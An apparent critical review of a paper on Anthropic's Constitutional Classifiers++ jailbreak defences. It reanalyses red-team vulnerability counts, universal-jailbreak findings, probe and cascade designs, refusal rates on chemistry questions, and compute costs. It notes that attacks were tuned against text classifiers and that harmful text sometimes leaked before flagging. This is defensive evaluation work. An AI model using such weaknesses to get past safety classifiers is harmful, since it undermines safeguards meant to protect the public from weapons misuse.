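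The ablation tests all four combinations of these changes. Attacks succeeded most often with neither change, less often with either one alone, and least often with both. The test is well designed because it compares the variants at the same refusal rate: the researchers reset each variant's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They also tested only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work had never been used in classifier training, which keeps near-copies of the training attacks out of the test.

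The best probe used activations from every layer of the model and let through about 1.4% of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges. It did better than the small classifier from the two-stage cascade and almost as well as the larger one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had earlier found, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, that linear probes performed only about as well as a classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

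The recorded attacks may favour the probe. If the red-teamers were attacking systems guarded by text classifiers, they adjusted their prompts to get past those classifiers and had no reason to adjust them to a probe. Cunningham and colleagues also note that they may underestimate attack success, because they count an attack as stopped if the answer is flagged at any point, even after some harmful text has appeared. In the 2025 system, such leaks happened in about 1.2% of attempts.

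### Equal averages, unequal groups

Matching the classifiers on WildChat equalizes only their average refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues mention that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the text classifiers did, but give no figure. A chemist could therefore face more refusals from the probe than from a text classifier with the same 0.1% rate on WildChat.

The 2025 results show how large such gaps can be. The classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to refusals on general traffic, but blocked an extra 3.4% of 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, which is much harder. At the same level of robustness, larger classifiers generally produced fewer false positives.

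The production system's average refusal rate of 0.050% can't show how often it refuses chemists, so the paper would be more useful to scientists if it gave the rate on their requests for all four systems.

### The ensemble weight

To combine two classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues average their outputs:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂.

For each pair, Constitutional Classifiers++ uses the α that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set, so the published rates are somewhat too low. The effect is probably small, because there is only one number to choose and equal weights did nearly as well for the most important pair, the probe and the larger classifier. The production system uses 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

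The test of weights is otherwise good because it covers a wide range of weights and resets the threshold to the same 0.1% refusal rate. The probe and the larger classifier together did much better than either alone, while adding the small text classifier to the larger one helped only modestly. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to lower correlation between the probe's scores and the larger classifier's. But they measure correlation using the ranking of all the attacks, and the share of attacks that both miss at the chosen threshold would be more direct evidence.

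### Thirteen, two, five and one

The vulnerability rates in the main table have up to four significant figures but are based on very few discoveries. The intervals in the table below assume that vulnerabilities turn up at random, in proportion to the number of queries.

| System | Vulnerabilities | Queries | 95% interval per thousand queries | One-sided p against last generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
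| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0100 to 0.0320 | – |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0011 to 0.0320 | 0.25 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0029 to 0.0205 | 0.11 |
| Production grade | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.0281 | 0.15 |

The p-values come from a conditional binomial test. Red-teamers found 15 vulnerabilities in the first two systems combined, and 24.5% of the queries went to the exchange classifier. If the two systems were equally robust, each vulnerability would have a 24.5% chance of being in the exchange classifier, and two or fewer of the 15 would be there about a quarter of the time.

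The production system has the lowest rate of the four, but one more discovery would have doubled it to 0.0101 and put the system third. The one-sided p-value for the comparison with the two-stage cascade is 0.51, so the counts provide almost no evidence about which of the two is more robust.

Even these p-values are probably too small, because the queries aren't independent. One red-teamer may send thousands of variations on one idea, and several successful attacks may share a method.

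There is better evidence that the three newer systems, which all read the prompt and answer together, have fewer vulnerabilities per query than the last generation. Together they had eight in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.045. This grouping was chosen after the results were known, so the result is suggestive at best, but it fits the lower refusal rates and the reason for building an exchange classifier.

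Ranking the systems firmly would take far more testing. If the published rates were correct, researchers would need roughly 700,000 queries per system for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between the production system and the previous generation at the 5% significance level. They would need about six million per system to detect a difference between the production system and the two-stage cascade.

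### What else changed between the tests

The vulnerability rates come from separate campaigns, and more than the guardrail changed between them.

| | Last generation | Exchange classifier | Two-stage cascade | Production grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Main classifier's base | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 3.5 | Haiku 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
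| Test questions | Original eight | Original eight | Four replaced | Four replaced |
| Rewards and access | Original rules | Original rules | Revised rules | Revised rules |

Cunningham and colleagues argue that the switch from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4 matters little, because the 2025 study found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. That study showed that Claude's own safety training stopped few of the red-teamers' prompts. But the protected model also affects how good an answer is once an attack gets through. Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on a set of hard science questions, but 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks. A model that keeps more of its ability under a jailbreak is more likely to produce an answer that counts as a success, which could make a newer system look less robust than it is.

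The revised rules could have moved the results in either direction. Red-teamers got the old questions and scoring lists to practise on, and the largest reward rose to $35,000. Both changes should help them find vulnerabilities. However, Anthropic paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. An attack that answers six of the eight questions still counts as high-risk, so red-teamers had less reason to pursue some of the attacks that were counted.

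Anthropic also stopped charging queries against a tester's credits. If testers send more queries when queries are free, the number of vulnerabilities found per query falls even if the number found per hour of work stays the same.

The query count, which is the denominator of the vulnerability rate, also depends on the guardrail being tested. To exclude people who used the programme for other purposes, the researchers counted only queries from users whom the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time. If a classifier blocks more attacks, more users pass the 5% mark, and adding their queries to the count lowers the vulnerability rate.

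### Discovery times and universal jailbreaks

Other measures may also support the ranking. The one vulnerability in the production system took 30 hours to find, the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems, and nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak for it.

The minimum discovery time is a poor way to compare systems with different numbers of discoveries. Suppose discovery times for every system followed the same exponential distribution, with a mean of 30 hours. The fastest of 13 discoveries would take 2.3 hours on average, and a single discovery would take 30. The production system would have the longest minimum on average simply because it had only one vulnerability.

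The paper's other discovery times don't favour the production system. The five vulnerabilities in the two-stage cascade took a mean of 33 hours to find, and the one universal jailbreak for the exchange classifier took 100 hours. These times are self-reported and leave out people who tried and failed. Total testing hours per vulnerability would be a better measure. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a total of 1,736 hours for the production system, and comparable totals for the other three systems would be useful.

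The lack of a universal jailbreak in the production system is also weak evidence that it differs from the last generation. Red-teamers found four in the last generation's 695,000 queries. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, there would still be a 37% chance that all four would turn up in the last generation's queries. Similarly, if the 2025 public trial had stopped after five days, Anthropic would have reported no universal jailbreak.

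Cunningham and colleagues write that no jailbreak of the two-stage cascade answered all eight questions in detail similar to an unguarded model's. This standard is harder for an attacker to meet than the one they use for the other systems, which requires only half the detail. They add in a footnote that experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The same could be true of the production system. The test shows that a universal jailbreak was hard for these red-teamers to find in the time they had, which is valuable to know even though the test doesn't rank the systems.

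### The last step is a trade

The production system used about an eighth as much compute as the two-stage cascade (3.5 versus 27.8), but its refusal rate was 0.050% rather than 0.036%, or 140 more refusals per million requests. The evidence can't show whether robustness changed.

In another version of the abstract, Cunningham and colleagues call the two-stage cascade the production-grade system and say they explored the probes afterwards. So they already considered the cascade good enough, and the last step mainly reduced the compute required.

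Anthropic says the production system would add roughly 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. By the same measure, the two-stage cascade would add an estimated 8%. The production system would therefore save compute equal to about 7% of what the model uses, with 140 extra refusals per million. That tradeoff may well be worthwhile, but only if those refusals don't fall mostly on scientists.

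Some of the extra refusals may also be correct, since the rate covers all traffic. (Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.) The traffic also differed, because the production figure comes from December 2025, when the team ran the system in the background on requests to Sonnet 4.5, while the earlier systems guarded other models. Running both systems on the same traffic, with thresholds set to refuse the same share, would show how much of the increase comes from the design.

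### Which baseline

Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The size of the drop depends heavily on which version of the original system is used as the baseline.

| Baseline | Refusals | Change to reach 0.050% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system, all CBRN weapons | 1.74% | −97% |
| 2025 system, chemical weapons only | 0.38% | −87% |
| Last generation, rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | −32% |
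| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | +39% |

The 0.38% is an increase over the unguarded model's refusal rate, so it excludes any flags on requests that Claude would have refused anyway. It corresponds to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, with a 95% interval from about 0.23% to 0.59%. Anthropic's 2025 announcement calls the increase statistically insignificant, probably because Anthropic treated the guarded and unguarded rates as separate samples. If the researchers added the classifiers to the same conversations and answers, the classifiers could only add refusals. All 19 differences would then be increases, which would be very strong evidence that the effect is real.

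The rebuilt version is the best baseline for judging the new techniques, because the same team calibrated it the same way as the exchange classifier. The rebuild alone accounted for 0.307 points of the 0.33-point fall from 0.38% to 0.050%. Much of this may come from the change in threshold. In 2025, the researchers allowed refusals to rise by up to 0.5 points on WildChat's longer conversations and accepted an FPR of up to 5% on single prompts. In 2026, they calibrated the rebuilt version to refuse 0.1% of WildChat.

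The headline 40-fold reduction in compute uses yet another baseline, the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four systems. Compared with the rebuilt last-generation system, compute fell about 29-fold. That is still by far the clearest improvement in the paper, since refusals fell by only a third and the fall in vulnerabilities could be due to chance.

### Checking the compute figures

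The cascade formula makes it possible to check the cost figures. Let the larger classifier cost 1 unit per exchange. The small one costs about a third of that and reads everything, and about 10% of traffic goes on to the larger one, so

total cost = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total, which matches the paper. Running the larger classifier on everything would take 2.3 times as much compute as the cascade.

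The overall reduction in compute fits less well. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the updated larger classifier alone uses one third of the compute of the original exchange classifier. Three times 2.3 is 6.9, but they report a 5.4-fold reduction. Rounding may explain part of the gap, because the one third and the 10% are both approximate. The threefold reduction seems to be the least accurate of these numbers, judging by the production figure. If the cascade uses 27.8 on the paper's scale, the larger classifier uses 27.8/0.433, or about 64, and running it on 5.5% of traffic uses 3.5, which matches the published figure. The updated classifier would then use only 2.3 times less compute than the original.

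In tests on recorded attacks, a cascade of the probe and the larger classifier beat the larger classifier alone while using a hundredth of the compute. That saving requires escalating only about 1% of exchanges to the larger classifier. In production, however, the system escalated 5.5%, so it used about one-eighteenth of the compute needed to run the larger classifier on everything.

None of these figures measures latency. Neither does the 23.7% overhead in the 2025 paper, which Sharma and colleagues calculated from the prices of input and output tokens. A probe that reuses existing activations should add very little latency, but an escalated exchange may have to wait for the larger classifier. If 5.5% of exchanges have to wait, the p95 latency includes that wait.
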